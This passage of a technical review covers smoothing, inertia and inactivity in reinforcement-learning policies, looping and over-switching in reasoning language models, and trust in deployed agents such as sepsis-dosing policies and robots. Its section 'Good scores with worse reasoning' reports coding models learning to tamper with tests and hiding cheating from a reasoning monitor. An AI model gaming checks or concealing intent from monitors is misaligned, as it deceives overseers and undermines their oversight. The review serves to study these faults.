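On average, $v^\top \nabla_a^2 Q\, v$ equals the sum of the curvatures in all the action dimensions, so a strong downward curve in one dimension can outweigh an upward curve in another. For example, curvatures of −5 and +2 sum to −3, so the penalty is zero even though the critic has a saddle rather than a peak. This may help explain why PAVE's critics had the right shape in only 64% of visited states on Walker and 66% on Ant, compared with 84–100% on the other four tasks. The Walker and Ant results are still large improvements on the 14% and 17% without PAVE.

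In Lee and colleagues' experiments with TD3, PAVE had the lowest smoothness score (lower is smoother) on all six tasks. It raised the return on five of them but lowered it on Reacher, from −3.55 to −4.02. The results with SAC were more mixed, and ASAP was smoother than PAVE on Ant, Hopper and Walker.

Two features of these experiments favour PAVE. Lee and colleagues searched for good PAVE weights and used different ones for TD3 and SAC on every task, but gave each competing method the same weights with both algorithms. Their largest gain with SAC, from 160.3 to 265.8 on LunarLander, also started from an unusually weak baseline. Kwak and Hwang got 279.2 on the same task using SAC without smoothing.

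PAVE slows training because computing its penalties takes extra work. Training steps per second fell from 35.6 to 25.0 on LunarLander and from 34.2 to 27.0 on Walker. The trained policy runs as fast as one trained without PAVE, since PAVE changes only the critic's training.

### Inertia, repetition and chunks

A policy can also have steadiness built in. Chen and colleagues' *Policy Inertia Controller* mixes the last action with a fresh choice:

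$$\pi(a \mid s_t, a_{t-1}) = \mu\,\mathbb{1}[a = a_{t-1}] + (1-\mu)\,\pi_{\text{core}}(a \mid s_t)$$

The agent repeats its last action with probability $\mu$ and otherwise chooses an action using an ordinary policy, called the core. A second network sets $\mu$ at every step from the current state and the last action.

If $\mu$ were fixed at 0.5 and the core chose between two actions with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, consecutive actions would differ 24% of the time instead of 48%. But the agent would also react more slowly. If the core suddenly assigned all its probability to the other action, the agent would switch one step late on average, or nine steps late if $\mu$ were 0.9. A learned $\mu$ can avoid this delay by dropping when a change is needed. Because the policy depends on its last action, it can also stick to a decision in a way that the memoryless network in Subaharan's experiment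 could not.

The theory gives little reason to expect an improvement. As noted earlier, the proof guarantees only that some version of the controller does no worse on switching or return, and a version with zero inertia meets that condition. Chen and colleagues also prove that training the two networks in turn does not make the combined policy worse as long as $\mu$ stays below a limit. If an update raises the core's value for every state and action by 1% of the largest possible advantage, that limit is about one in four million for $\gamma = 0.99$ and long episodes.

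The case for the controller therefore rests on experiments. In training curves from four driving tasks and four Atari games, with five seeds each, it switched less than DQN and SAC and earned similar returns. The reduction in switching was larger on a two-way road with twice as much traffic. When the researchers forced $\mu$ to stay above a high minimum, switching fell further but returns fell too, which suggests the agent needs to be able to turn its inertia off.

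*Action repetition* makes the agent commit in advance. In Chen and colleagues' version, the agent chooses an action and whether to hold it for one, two, four or eight steps. This reduced switching somewhat on the two driving tasks they report, but the return was lower than with the inertia controller after the same amount of driving. They attribute the lower return to slower learning, because an agent that holds an action for eight steps makes only one decision in that time. Repetition is also a safety problem, because if another car brakes just after the agent has committed to eight steps of acceleration, the agent can't respond for seven more steps, whereas the inertia controller can reconsider at every step.

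With *action chunking*, the policy outputs a short sequence of future actions at once. The actions can differ, so a robot arm can follow a smooth curve instead of repeating one movement. If the robot carries out the whole sequence before observing again, it has the same blind period as with action repetition. Replanning earlier shortens that period, but the action may jump where one sequence replaces another. Lee and colleagues mention chunking as an alternative to PAVE but don't include it in their benchmark comparison, so its return and smoothness can't be compared with those of the methods they tested.

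Some designs limit how sharply the network's output can change with its input. One of these, LipsNet, did poorly on its own in Kwak and Hwang's tests with SAC. On Walker, it had a smoothness score of 0.915 (lower is smoother) and a return of 3942, compared with 0.823 and 4476 for ordinary SAC. Adding ASAP to LipsNet lowered the score to 0.485 and raised the return to 4475.

### Why not filter the actions afterwards?

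Engineers often smooth a noisy signal with a filter, such as an average of its recent values. They could also filter a trained policy's actions without changing how it is trained, but the filter would delay each action's full effect, and the policy learned with actions that took full effect at once.

Mysore and colleagues tested filters on their noiseless tracking task, where the ideal rule is to move by exactly the observed distance from the goal. They tuned the filters on a classical PID controller, then applied them to a well-trained neural network. A median filter and an exponential moving average, which gives recent actions more weight, caused slight overshoot and oscillation. A finite impulse response filter, which takes a weighted average of a fixed number of recent actions, caused a complete loss of control.

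Even the ideal rule can fail this way. Suppose that a filter replaces each move with the average of the last five chosen moves, and that the agent starts at rest at a distance of 1. Only a fifth of the first move takes effect, so the agent still observes a distance of 0.8 and chooses another large move, though most of the first is still on its way. The distance runs

1, 0.80, 0.44, −0.01, −0.45, −0.81, −0.80, …

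The agent overshoots, turns back and overshoots again. Successive swings reach 0.81, 0.84 and 0.88, and they keep growing. If the filter averages four moves or fewer, the swings eventually die out. A policy that moved only part of the distance could tolerate a longer filter.

Training with the filter in place doesn't automatically solve the problem, because the agent can't observe how much of its earlier actions the filter has yet to pass on. In preliminary tests by Mysore and colleagues, training with a filter could fail completely if the agent wasn't also given a history of recent states. With a history, training sometimes worked on simple tasks, but not on the drone. These tests are limited evidence against filters in general, but they do show that engineers should test the policy and filter together, since a filter that works well with one controller can destabilise another.

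### Can smoothing make a policy inactive?

A policy that outputs the same action in every state pays no penalty under CAPS, ASAP, L2C2 or DAMPER. An inertia controller with $\mu = 1$ never switches either. PAVE's curvature penalty might seem to prevent this, but it doesn't. Take a critic of the form

$$Q(s,a) = f(s) - (a - a_0)^2$$

for a single continuous action. Its peak is always at $a_0$, so the best action never changes. The slope doesn't depend on the state, which makes $L_1$ and $L_2$ zero, and the curvature is −2, which makes $L_3$ zero as well. PAVE's penalties guard against a flat critic, not an unresponsive one.

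In all of these methods, only the ordinary reward objective keeps the policy responsive, and a strong enough smoothing penalty can outweigh it. None of the published comparisons here includes a do-nothing baseline or measures how much the policy's actions change as evidence grows stronger. On tasks such as Hopper, a low return would reveal complete inactivity, because a robot that doesn't move its leg correctly soon falls over. But a policy that had stopped responding to rare events, and only to those, could still score well.

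Smoothing may also slow useful reactions. The drone followed its pilot less accurately with CAPS than with Neuroflight, and CAPS agents on Pendulum and LunarLander took longer to reach their goals. Kwak and Hwang argue that ASAP doesn't make agents less responsive, because returns held up on tasks that need dynamic interaction, such as turning a cube in a robot hand. This evidence is indirect, since an average return can hide a few late reactions.

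The best test comes from *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, which ran policies on a real four-legged robot, a Unitree Go2. The robot received six commands to move or turn in different directions, each lasting 1.5 seconds and followed by a half-second pause. After 8,000 training iterations, the robot with the revised L2C2 penalty followed these commands less accurately than the one without it. After 20,000, their accuracy did not differ significantly, and the robot with the penalty used less energy.

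The researchers then removed the pauses and doubled the sideways speed. The robot without the penalty fell over, while the smoothed one kept following the commands. This second test was a video demonstration rather than a measured comparison, but it shows that a robot can still respond to commands under strong smoothing. The results at 8,000 iterations also suggest that engineers can mistake a policy that needs more training for one that smoothing has permanently slowed.

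The earlier noise test by Lee and colleagues, which increased observation noise tenfold, covers the opposite case, in which a good policy should not react. On Walker, the PAVE policy's return barely changed (5569 to 5537), but its smoothness score, where lower is smoother, rose by 43%, compared with 19% for TD3 alone. On LunarLander, PAVE's score doubled from 0.63 to 1.26 and its return fell from 254.5 to 219.1. PAVE still had the lower score and the higher return at every noise level on both tasks, but its smoothness advantage shrank as the noise grew.

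## Do language models trained with reinforcement learning show the same patterns?

Language models abandon plans too early, repeat themselves in loops and sometimes decline to answer, so they have their own versions of oscillation and inactivity. It is harder to say whether reinforcement learning causes these faults, because it is only the last stage of training. Models first learn to predict ordinary text, and many also go through *distillation*, in which they learn to imitate a stronger model's answers. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, researchers have to compare the same model before and after it, or train copies of one model on different rewards, and few studies do either. Most of the evidence also comes from open models of 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

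### Tokens, thoughts and tool calls

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. *TRE* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard reinforcement learning setup for language models, in which the state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token, from a vocabulary of about 150,000. On a maths problem, the model receives a reward only at the end, 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. *TRE* sets $\gamma = 1$, so a correct solution earns a return of 1 whether the model got there directly or changed its plan twenty times. The average return is therefore the share of problems the model solves.

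The action oscillation ratio is useless for language models, because neighbouring tokens differ in almost any sensible text. Researchers instead count switches between lines of reasoning, or "thoughts". For an agent that uses software, the natural step to measure may be a tool call, such as a web search. Unlike Subaharan's network, a language model can also use what it has written so far, which can help it stick to a plan but can also keep it in a loop.

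Confidence also becomes ambiguous. A model that settled on the answer 42 several hundred tokens earlier may assign a probability of 0.99 to writing "42" at the end. This is the probability of the next token, and it is only weak evidence that 42 is right.

### Switching between lines of reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, studied two early ones, QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1. They used another language model to split each response wherever a phrase such as "alternatively" marked a real change of approach. On AIME 2024, 30 problems from an American school competition, wrong responses contained 418% more switches and 225% more tokens than right ones.

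Hard problems could explain both the switching and the errors, so Wang and colleagues checked whether the abandoned thoughts could have led to correct answers. They judged that the first of 25 thoughts in one answer would have solved the problem if the model had continued it. The model dropped it after 411 tokens, wrote about 7,270 more and then guessed.

They report that over 70% of wrong answers contained at least one such correct thought. This figure is less reliable than it looks because the two language models that judged the thoughts were given the correct answer and, in a test, wrongly accepted 18% of the bad thoughts. If those errors are independent, an answer with six bad thoughts has about a 70% chance of containing at least one that the judges accept as correct.

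Wang and colleagues also tried to reduce the switching directly, which is better evidence. For the first 600 tokens of each thought, they subtracted 3 from the logits of words that signal a switch, which divides the odds of writing such a word by about 20. They didn't retrain the models.

| Model and test | Switching words per answer | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview, hardest MATH500 problems | 12.6 → 5.7 | 83.1% → 83.7% |
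| QwQ-32B-Preview, GPQA Diamond (science) | 21.1 → 7.3 | 57.6% → 59.1% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, AIME 2024 | 16.1 → 13.9 | 38.3% → 44.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, AIME 2024 | 8.2 → 4.5 | 61.4% → 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 13.8 → 5.7 | 73.8% → 74.8% |

Accuracy rose in every row, so some of the switching was harmful. But most of it seems to have done very little harm. In four of the five rows, the penalty removed between 45% and 65% of the switching words and raised accuracy by less than 3 points. The largest gain came with the smallest reduction in switching. Accuracy also depended on the penalty's strength and duration, ranging from 35.2% to 39.8% on the earlier AIME problems that Wang and colleagues used for tuning.

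Their measure of underthinking is the share of a wrong answer that comes after the first correct thought. It has the familiar flaw that a model with no correct thoughts gets a perfect score of zero.

These results don't show that reinforcement learning causes the switching, because Wang and colleagues compared the reasoning models with conventional ones, such as Llama-3.3-70B, rather than with the same models before reinforcement learning. The distilled model in the table learned its style by imitating DeepSeek-R1, and it switches too. *SmartSwitch* (2025) also found premature switching in distilled models, more often on harder problems and in wrong answers. A model can therefore learn to switch by imitation, although its teacher may have learned it through reinforcement learning.

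### Models that repeat themselves

A reasoning model can also get stuck repeating the same passage until it reaches its length limit. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) counted an answer as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable token, Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 looped in 76% of answers to AIME problems at 1.5 billion parameters and 37% at 32 billion. Sampling at higher temperatures made looping much rarer.

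Here, sampling gives the model a chance to leave the loop that the deterministic version gets stuck in. In the gauge task, sampling has the opposite effect and causes an otherwise steady policy to switch.

One model spent its answer repeatedly deriving the same fact about how to sort a two-letter word. It kept writing new tokens but made no progress, much like the grid-world agent that paced back and forth to avoid water.

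Pipis and colleagues explain how imitation can produce this behaviour even if the teacher never loops. Suppose that at a fork with five branches, the teacher takes the correct branch with probability 0.7 and goes back to the start with probability 0.3. The student can't tell which branch is correct, so its best imitation spreads the 0.7 evenly:

$$\text{each branch: } \frac{0.7}{5} = 0.14, \qquad \text{going back: } 0.3$$

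A greedy teacher would take the correct branch, but a greedy student goes back every time it reaches the fork. With only two branches, the student would give each a probability of 0.35 and would at least try one. The student averages over situations it can't tell apart, as in the imitation problem behind Subaharan's prior.

In a test of this, a small network trained on such walks reached the goal in 5.48% of cases with greedy decoding, worse than the 20% from picking a branch at random. When the training walks also included some wrong turns, sampling raised its success rate to about 72% by stopping most of the looping. Its walks were still 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's, because sampling does not teach the network which branch to take.

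Loops can also start from a near-tie. In a second experiment, the teacher chose evenly among the branches, and the network learned probabilities of roughly 0.2 each, with small errors. Those errors persisted, so the same branch had the highest probability on consecutive visits about 80% of the time. Under greedy decoding, the network therefore kept re-entering the same dead ends instead of switching between branches, and it found the goal in 44% of cases, compared with about 99% when it sampled. Training on walks that favoured unvisited branches removed the greedy loops completely.

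Once a loop starts, the model's confidence in continuing it grows. In the small network, this happened when just one training example in a thousand was a walk that looped forever. The probability of going back then climbed towards 1 as the loop continued. The model's confidence rises within a single answer, without new evidence. The rise is gradual, so a measure of the largest one-step change could miss it.

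Pipis and colleagues compared one family of models before and after reinforcement learning. Phi-4-reasoning was trained by distillation, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus is the same model after a light round of reinforcement learning. The two models looped about equally often. This suggests that reinforcement learning didn't cause these loops or fix them, though one family isn't much evidence and heavier training might have had an effect.

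In the same study, QwQ-32B, whose developers used reinforcement learning, also looped less than models trained by imitation. It looped in 4% of greedy answers, while a 1.5-billion-parameter student that imitated it looped in 30%. The student's much smaller size accounts for some of that difference. R1's distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen is about as large as QwQ-32B and looped in 37%, but the two learned from different data, which may also explain part of the difference.

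### How training sharpens confidence

The evidence that reinforcement learning changes confidence is much stronger. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with ordinary PPO and tracked the average probability of its most likely token. On MATH (competition problems) and Countdown (combining given numbers to reach a target), this probability rose quickly to about 0.99. On a task rewarded by a learned model of human preferences, it rose more slowly, to about 0.88.

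The measurements follow the same model throughout, so the rise happened during reinforcement learning. Changing the training objective gave a different result. The method, TRE, rewards the model for spreading its probability only among plausible tokens. In the version below, the plausible tokens are the smallest set that together have 99% of the probability.

| Task | Score before training | Score with PPO | Score with TRE | Top-token probability, PPO | Top-token probability, TRE |
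|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 51.06% | 57.04% | 58.28% | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Countdown | 2.54% | 64.12% | 66.96% | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Preference reward | 0.004 | 3.24 | 3.88 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

TRE matched or beat PPO with lower confidence, so PPO's near-certainty wasn't necessary for its score. The near-certainty also didn't mean that the model was usually right. On MATH, the PPO model's most likely token had an average probability of 0.99, but the model solved only 57% of the problems.

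A model with an average of 0.99 can still write different answers to the same prompt. If the most likely token had a probability of 0.99 at every step of a 500-token answer, the chance of sampling it every time would be only 0.7%. The average also doesn't show where the uncertainty is. It would be the same if one token had a probability of 1 at 490 of those steps and two tokens were equally likely at the other ten. Because the average pools all the tokens in a training batch, it can't show whether confidence changed smoothly or jumped within an answer.

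Huang and colleagues attribute the sharper rise on the two reasoning tasks to their all-or-nothing rewards. That's plausible, but the preference task also differs in its prompts and in what counts as a good answer, so settling the question would require testing two kinds of reward on the same task.

The ordinary entropy bonus, which keeps many conventional agents exploring, works badly for language models. It spreads probability over all 150,000 tokens, nearly all of which are nonsense at any given point. If the bonus moves a total probability of $\varepsilon$ to tokens that ruin the answer at each step, the chance of avoiding them for $T$ steps is $(1-\varepsilon)^T$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, that is 60% for 512 tokens but only 0.03% for 8,192. In the experiments, the strongest bonus lowered accuracy on Countdown by 30 points when answers could have at most 32 tokens, and by 64 points,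 to almost zero, when they could have 512.

### When does it pay to answer?

A language model can be passive by declining to answer. Wang and colleagues mention a less deliberate version, in which reasoning models working on a set of radio puzzles often wrote "I give up" partway through. Declining is sometimes right. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns $-\lambda$ and abstaining earns 0, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model's chance of being right, $q$, is above $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, the same threshold as for the robot arm.

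*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) lets the user choose the threshold. The prompt states a target accuracy $p$, and training sets the penalty for a wrong answer to $\lambda = p/(1-p)$, so the expected reward for answering is positive exactly when the probability of being right, $q$, exceeds $p$. If $q$ is 70%, the expected reward is 0.4 at a target of 0.5 and −2 at a target of 0.9. This setup is a good test of responsiveness because the policy observes the penalty and an evaluator can change it without retraining.

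An earlier attempt at the same idea failed the test. When He and colleagues reproduced it, the model abstained about equally often at targets of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. They trace the failure to GRPO, a popular algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares them. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

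In a group of eight with four wrong answers and four abstentions, each wrong answer loses 0.11 at a target of 0.1 and 9 at a target of 0.9. After the division, each wrong answer gets −1 and each abstention gets +1 in both cases, so the size of the penalty is lost. Only groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions preserve any information about it. Such groups were rare and became rarer during training.

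He and colleagues removed the division. This exposed the model to huge penalties at high targets, so they also scaled the rewards down as training went on, by a factor that leaves the threshold at $p$. Averaged over eight tests, Qwen3-4B-Base now abstained on about 19% of questions at a target of 0.1 and answered 68% of the rest correctly. At a target of 0.9, it abstained on 49% and answered 81% of the rest correctly.

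At the 90% target, the model declines 49% of questions. A rough estimate, which treats the averages as if they came from one pool of questions, suggests that declining more questions than at the low target was sensible on average. From the low target to the high one, correct answers fall from 55% to 41% of all questions, and wrong answers fall from 26% to 10%. The model would therefore have got about 46% of the extra declined questions right, far below the 90% target.

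The model instead answers too much, since its accuracy at the 0.9 target is still only 81%. He and colleagues also compute a score that gives $1-p$ for a correct answer, $-p$ for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, averaged over targets $p$ from 0 to 0.9. A model that always abstains scores 0. Their model scores 0.153 on average over the eight tests, but −0.107 on SimpleQA-Verified and −0.048 on AA-Omniscience, two tests of factual knowledge on which it would have done better by never answering. Standard training, which rewards only correct answers, did worse still on these two tests (−0.213 and −0.173).

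In this case, reinforcement learning clearly shapes the behaviour. The methods started from the same base model, and how often the model abstained varied depending on the reward and how the algorithm used it.

### Does a tiny change in reward cause a jump?

Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, argues that reinforcement learning makes language models brittle because many different answers earn the same reward. If two actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make one of them the only best choice, and the optimal policy jumps. These jumps occur between policies for different rewards and are not changes of confidence within an answer.

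The values themselves are stable. If the reward changes by at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere, the optimal values change by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The instability comes from choosing the maximum. To prove it, Xu takes a state in which actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ tie and raises the value of $a_2$ by $\varepsilon$. He then works backwards to the reward that would produce these values:

$$R(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big]$$

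This reward differs from the original by at most $\varepsilon(1+\gamma)$. However small $\varepsilon$ is, $a_2$ is now the unique best action, so a policy that chose $a_1$ has to switch.

The mathematics is sound, but it rests on two assumptions that often fail in practice. One is a discount factor below 1. Huang and colleagues trained with $\gamma = 1$, where the bound $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ becomes infinite. This doesn't matter much for the jump, because if the only reward comes at the end of an answer and changes by at most $\varepsilon$, the optimal values also change by at most $\varepsilon$, which can still break the tie.

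The other assumption, that training finds the exact optimum, matters a great deal. Suppose that short and long correct solutions both earn 1, and a designer subtracts a small penalty from the long ones. The exact optimum jumps to "always short". A real policy has to learn its way there, and ordinary policy-gradient training learns at a rate proportional to the difference in reward. With the step size from the robot-arm example, going from 50% short solutions to 90% would take this many average updates:

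| Penalty on long solutions | Updates, ordinary policy gradient | Updates if GRPO divides by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,300 | 53 |
| 0.001 | 130,000 | 53 |
| 0.000001 | 130 million | 53 |

In the middle column, the cliff becomes a very gentle slope. For comparison, Huang and colleagues trained for 300 to 400 steps. The right-hand column follows from He and colleagues' analysis of GRPO, for large groups in which every solution is correct. Rewards within such a group differ only by the tiny penalty, and dividing by the standard deviation scales it up to full size. Implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation, which would dampen the smallest penalties. If a group also contains wrong answers, the difference between right and wrong dominates the rewards and the penalty stays negligible. Neither paper draws this connection, but it suggests that the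 choice of algorithm largely determines whether Xu's cliff appears in practice.

Xu's proposed remedy is an entropy bonus, which makes the optimal policy change smoothly with the reward. With a bonus of weight $\alpha$, he proves that the probability of any set of actions shifts by at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2\alpha(1-\gamma)}$$

This guarantee is too loose to be useful for language models. For $\alpha = 0.001$, $\gamma = 0.999$ and a reward change of 0.01, the limit is 5,000, but a probability can't shift by more than 1. A larger $\alpha$ would tighten the limit, but the experiments by Huang and colleagues show that a large entropy bonus causes problems in long answers.

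Xu also trained two copies of a 72-billion-parameter model on the same data, with one of the three reward models slightly different between them, and the copies performed quite differently on tests of safety and human values. Removing about 200 ambiguous prompts from the training data also changed the results a lot. These differences may come from the changes he made, but he describes only one model per condition. Two runs with identical rewards might have differed as much, and Xu notes that noise in training causes variation between runs.

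His other evidence is a review of published cases, but some of them involve reward changes that aren't small. In one, a length penalty of 0.0003 per token taught a model to write solutions of a requested length. A solution that misses the target by 1,000 tokens loses 0.3, almost a third of the reward for a correct answer, though Xu treats the penalty as a tie-breaker. A reward change that large can cause a large change in behaviour without a cliff.

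### Good scores with worse reasoning

The cases in Xu's review are more convincing as evidence that reward can hide bad behaviour. In OpenAI's experiments with o3-mini models on coding tasks, a weak grader checked only whether the program passed its tests. The model learned to tamper with the tests, and its rate of attempted cheating rose to nearly 80%. A stronger grader that penalised tampering prevented this. When researchers instead penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the model cheated less than before, but the monitor almost never caught the cheating that remained.

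In another study, evaluators rated a model's performance 9.4 points higher after it was trained on human feedback, but its actual correctness fell by 1.8 points. A third study trained several Qwen models to reason better. They solved more problems but followed instructions, such as those about answer format, less reliably.

These studies compare models before and after reinforcement learning, or under different rewards, so they support a causal claim. But the faults they found are dishonesty and carelessness, which an evaluator could see in a single finished answer. The closest case to a temporal fault is in the section on inactivity, where one of a pair of maths agents became nearly passive during reinforcement learning while the team's score barely changed.

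## When should these patterns lower trust in a deployed agent?

An unsteady agent deserves less trust when people use its timing to decide what to do. A nurse has to work out what a jump in a recommended dose means, and a driver has to do the same when the car ahead changes lanes. Jitter can mislead both of them even when it doesn't lower the agent's reward.

### What an overseer needs from an agent

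An overseer needs to predict the agent's next action, have time to stop it, and be able to tell from a change of action that circumstances have changed. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) makes a similar distinction for robots, calling a robot *predictable* if someone who knows the task can anticipate its motion and *legible* if its motion reveals its goal. A robot can be one without the other, since an exaggerated movement may make the goal obvious but be hard to anticipate.

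Oscillation makes an agent's next action hard to predict and makes a change of action poor evidence that circumstances have changed. Suppose circumstances change at 2% of steps. A steady agent switches actions at 90% of those steps and at 1% of the others. An oscillating agent also switches at 90% of those steps, but at 40% of the others.

| Agent | Chance that circumstances changed, after a switch | The same chance, after no switch |
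|---|---|---|
| Steady | 65% | 0.2% |
| Restless | 4% | 0.3% |
| Inactive | It never switches | 2% |

The steady and restless agents both catch 90% of the changes, but an overseer who investigated every switch by the restless agent would find no change 96% of the time.

The inactive agent is predictable, and nobody needs to hurry to stop it. But its behaviour carries no information, so the overseer has to notice every change without its help and may find out too late that the agent isn't going to act.

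An abrupt confidence shift can leave an overseer no time to intervene, even when the agent follows the optimal rule for the gauge task. Making that rule more gradual would lower its return, so it is better to show the overseer the running probability of a rise, which went from 0.27 to 0.71 to 0.97 before the agent acted. That gives two steps' notice, which helps if the steps are a minute apart but not if they are a tenth of a second apart.

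### Sudden changes of dose in sepsis treatment

The best-documented medical case is sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors often treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The body clears half a dose of norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, within seconds or minutes, so changing the dose acts quickly. Cutting the dose sharply can make blood pressure collapse, and raising it sharply can cause dangerously high pressure or an irregular heartbeat.

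In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020) trained a policy on hospital records with reinforcement learning. The reward depended on patient survival and measures of organ failure, but not on changes in dose. The policy chose among five vasopressor levels, from none to a top level with a median dose of 0.786 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Doctors usually consider anything over 0.5 high. The researchers counted the test patients whose dose went from none to the top level, or back, in one step.

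| Policy | Patients with such a jump | Share of time on vasopressors | Estimated return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.6% (57 of 2,160) | 15% | 7.16 |
| Learned policy | 35% (756) | 38% | 10.9 |
| Modified policy | 7.9% (170) | 24% | 8.07 |

The learned policy had the highest estimated return and by far the most jumps. It had more jumps partly because it used vasopressors more, and a patient who never gets the drug can't have a jump. But using the drug 2.5 times as often probably doesn't explain why thirteen times as many patients had jumps.

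For the modified policy, Jia and colleagues added the latest change of dose to the policy's inputs and a penalty for large jumps to the training loss, but they didn't test the two changes separately. As written, the penalty depends only on which dose the network ranks highest. A tiny adjustment to the network usually doesn't change which dose that is, so the penalty would provide no gradient for training. Unless their code handles this differently, the extra input may account for most of the improvement. The benchmark paper *ICU-Sepsis* (2024) warns that policies based only on the patient's current state may change vasopressor doses suddenly and often.

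Removing most of the jumps also removed three-quarters of the estimated improvement over clinicians. That would be a large loss if the improvement were real, but the returns are estimates from a model fitted to the records, and nobody gave these doses to patients.

There is good reason to doubt such estimates. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) studied the common practice of grouping medical records into fixed blocks of time, with four hours the standard in sepsis research. In real intensive-care records, grouping often made an insulin adjustment appear to come before the glucose reading that had prompted it. The researchers also trained agents on data from 30 virtual diabetes patients and had them treat those patients in a simulator. Every agent trained on four-hour blocks did worse than the simulated clinician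 that had produced the data. Yet the standard retrospective evaluation predicted that agents trained on grouped data would do 1.5 to 3 times as well as that clinician.

The simulator modeled diabetes, not sepsis, and its random decision times may have made grouping look worse than it is. The result still weakens the sepsis case as an example of a fault hidden by high reward, because the reward may not have been high.

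The length of the steps also affects how dangerous the jumps would be. If two recommendations are four hours apart, a nurse could raise the dose gradually in between. A jump is most dangerous if a pump carries out each recommendation immediately. It's unclear how many of the jumps were faults, because they were counted without checking whether the patient had suddenly got worse.

### When the dangerous choice is to do nothing

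In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) tested another sepsis policy, the AI Clinician, for harmful inactivity as well as overdoses. The AI Clinician was also trained by reinforcement learning and recommends doses of the same two treatments. Experts defined four hazardous decisions, including giving a patient with low blood pressure no vasopressors and little or no fluid.

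The human clinicians had left low blood pressure untreated at 53.7% of the 29,089 points in the records where it occurred. The AI Clinician recommended this less often, so here the learned policy was less passive than the people it learned from. It also did better on two of the other hazards, with no clear difference on the fourth. The clinicians may have had good reasons for not treating low pressure, because they more often did this in patients who were otherwise fairly well.

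When the researchers added a penalty for the four hazards and retrained the policy, hazardous decisions fell from 20,079 to 18,929 out of 984,269. The estimated return fell from 99.5 to 90, partly because the new reward subtracts points for the hazards.

This is close to a responsiveness test, since it identifies situations that require treatment and checks whether the policy treats. But each of the four hazards concerns a single decision, so a policy could pass all four tests and still jump between no vasopressor and the top dose whenever blood pressure was normal.

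A doctor who reviews the recommendations may catch some of the bad ones. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical-care physicians imperfect AI advice on six difficult cases. Physicians who received simple recommendations chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions, whereas always following the advice would have achieved 31.8%. The experiment varied the type of advice but not its steadiness, so it doesn't show whether physicians would do as well with a sequence of recommended doses that jump up and down.

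### Cars that change lanes and machines that stop

Other people on the road also have to interpret a driving agent's behaviour. Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train agents that kept switching lanes. On a real road, a driver behind one of these agents might brake for a lane change that the agent was about to reverse. Chen and colleagues warn about this kind of danger, but their evidence comes from a simulator.

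Stopping is sometimes, but not always, the safe choice for an agent that is behaving incoherently. Simulated pedestrians walked into the service robot described earlier, which used a reinforcement-learned navigation policy, when a safety rule stopped it too soon.

A stationary car can be much more dangerous. Suppose a self-driving car stops in its lane just past a bend, where the driver behind can see it from only 80 metres away. The second car is travelling at 30 metres per second, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. Stopping would take 109 metres, so the second car hits the first at about 20 metres per second. If training neither rewards nor penalises any stop, it gives the agent no incentive to stop somewhere safer.

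People nearby may also misread the stop. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* points out that hesitation can reflect caution, yielding, replanning or failure. Someone waiting to cross the road needs to know which it is.

### How people judge a hesitant robot

The most useful recent experiment on trust is by Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*. In an online study, they showed 326 people videos of a robot arm that was meant to put a water bottle in the bin. A person was secretly controlling the arm, so participants were reacting to behaviour that a learned policy might show, rather than to a learned policy.

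Before and after each video, participants bet $2 on either the robot or a coin toss and rated how sure they were. The bet and rating together gave a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to +5 (very confident in the robot). Each figure below is the average change in that score across about 30 people.

| What the robot did | Then the video ended | Then it binned the bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle without gripping it | −3.40 | +0.23 |
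| Froze for 15 seconds | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Threw away a stapler | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Threw away a reusable flask | +0.19 | +1.93 |
| Made no error | | +1.31 |

Freezing lowered confidence more than any of the smooth but wrong actions did, but the evidence for a difference between the failures is weak. The p-value rose from 0.034 to 0.068 after correction for multiple tests. Each average had a standard error of over 0.8, so the gap between the freeze and the marker pen could easily be chance.

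The right-hand column suggests that people don't object much to hesitation itself. When the robot froze and then finished the job, their confidence rose about as much as when it made no error. In the left-hand column, the robot froze and failed, so the drop of 2.46 combines both effects.

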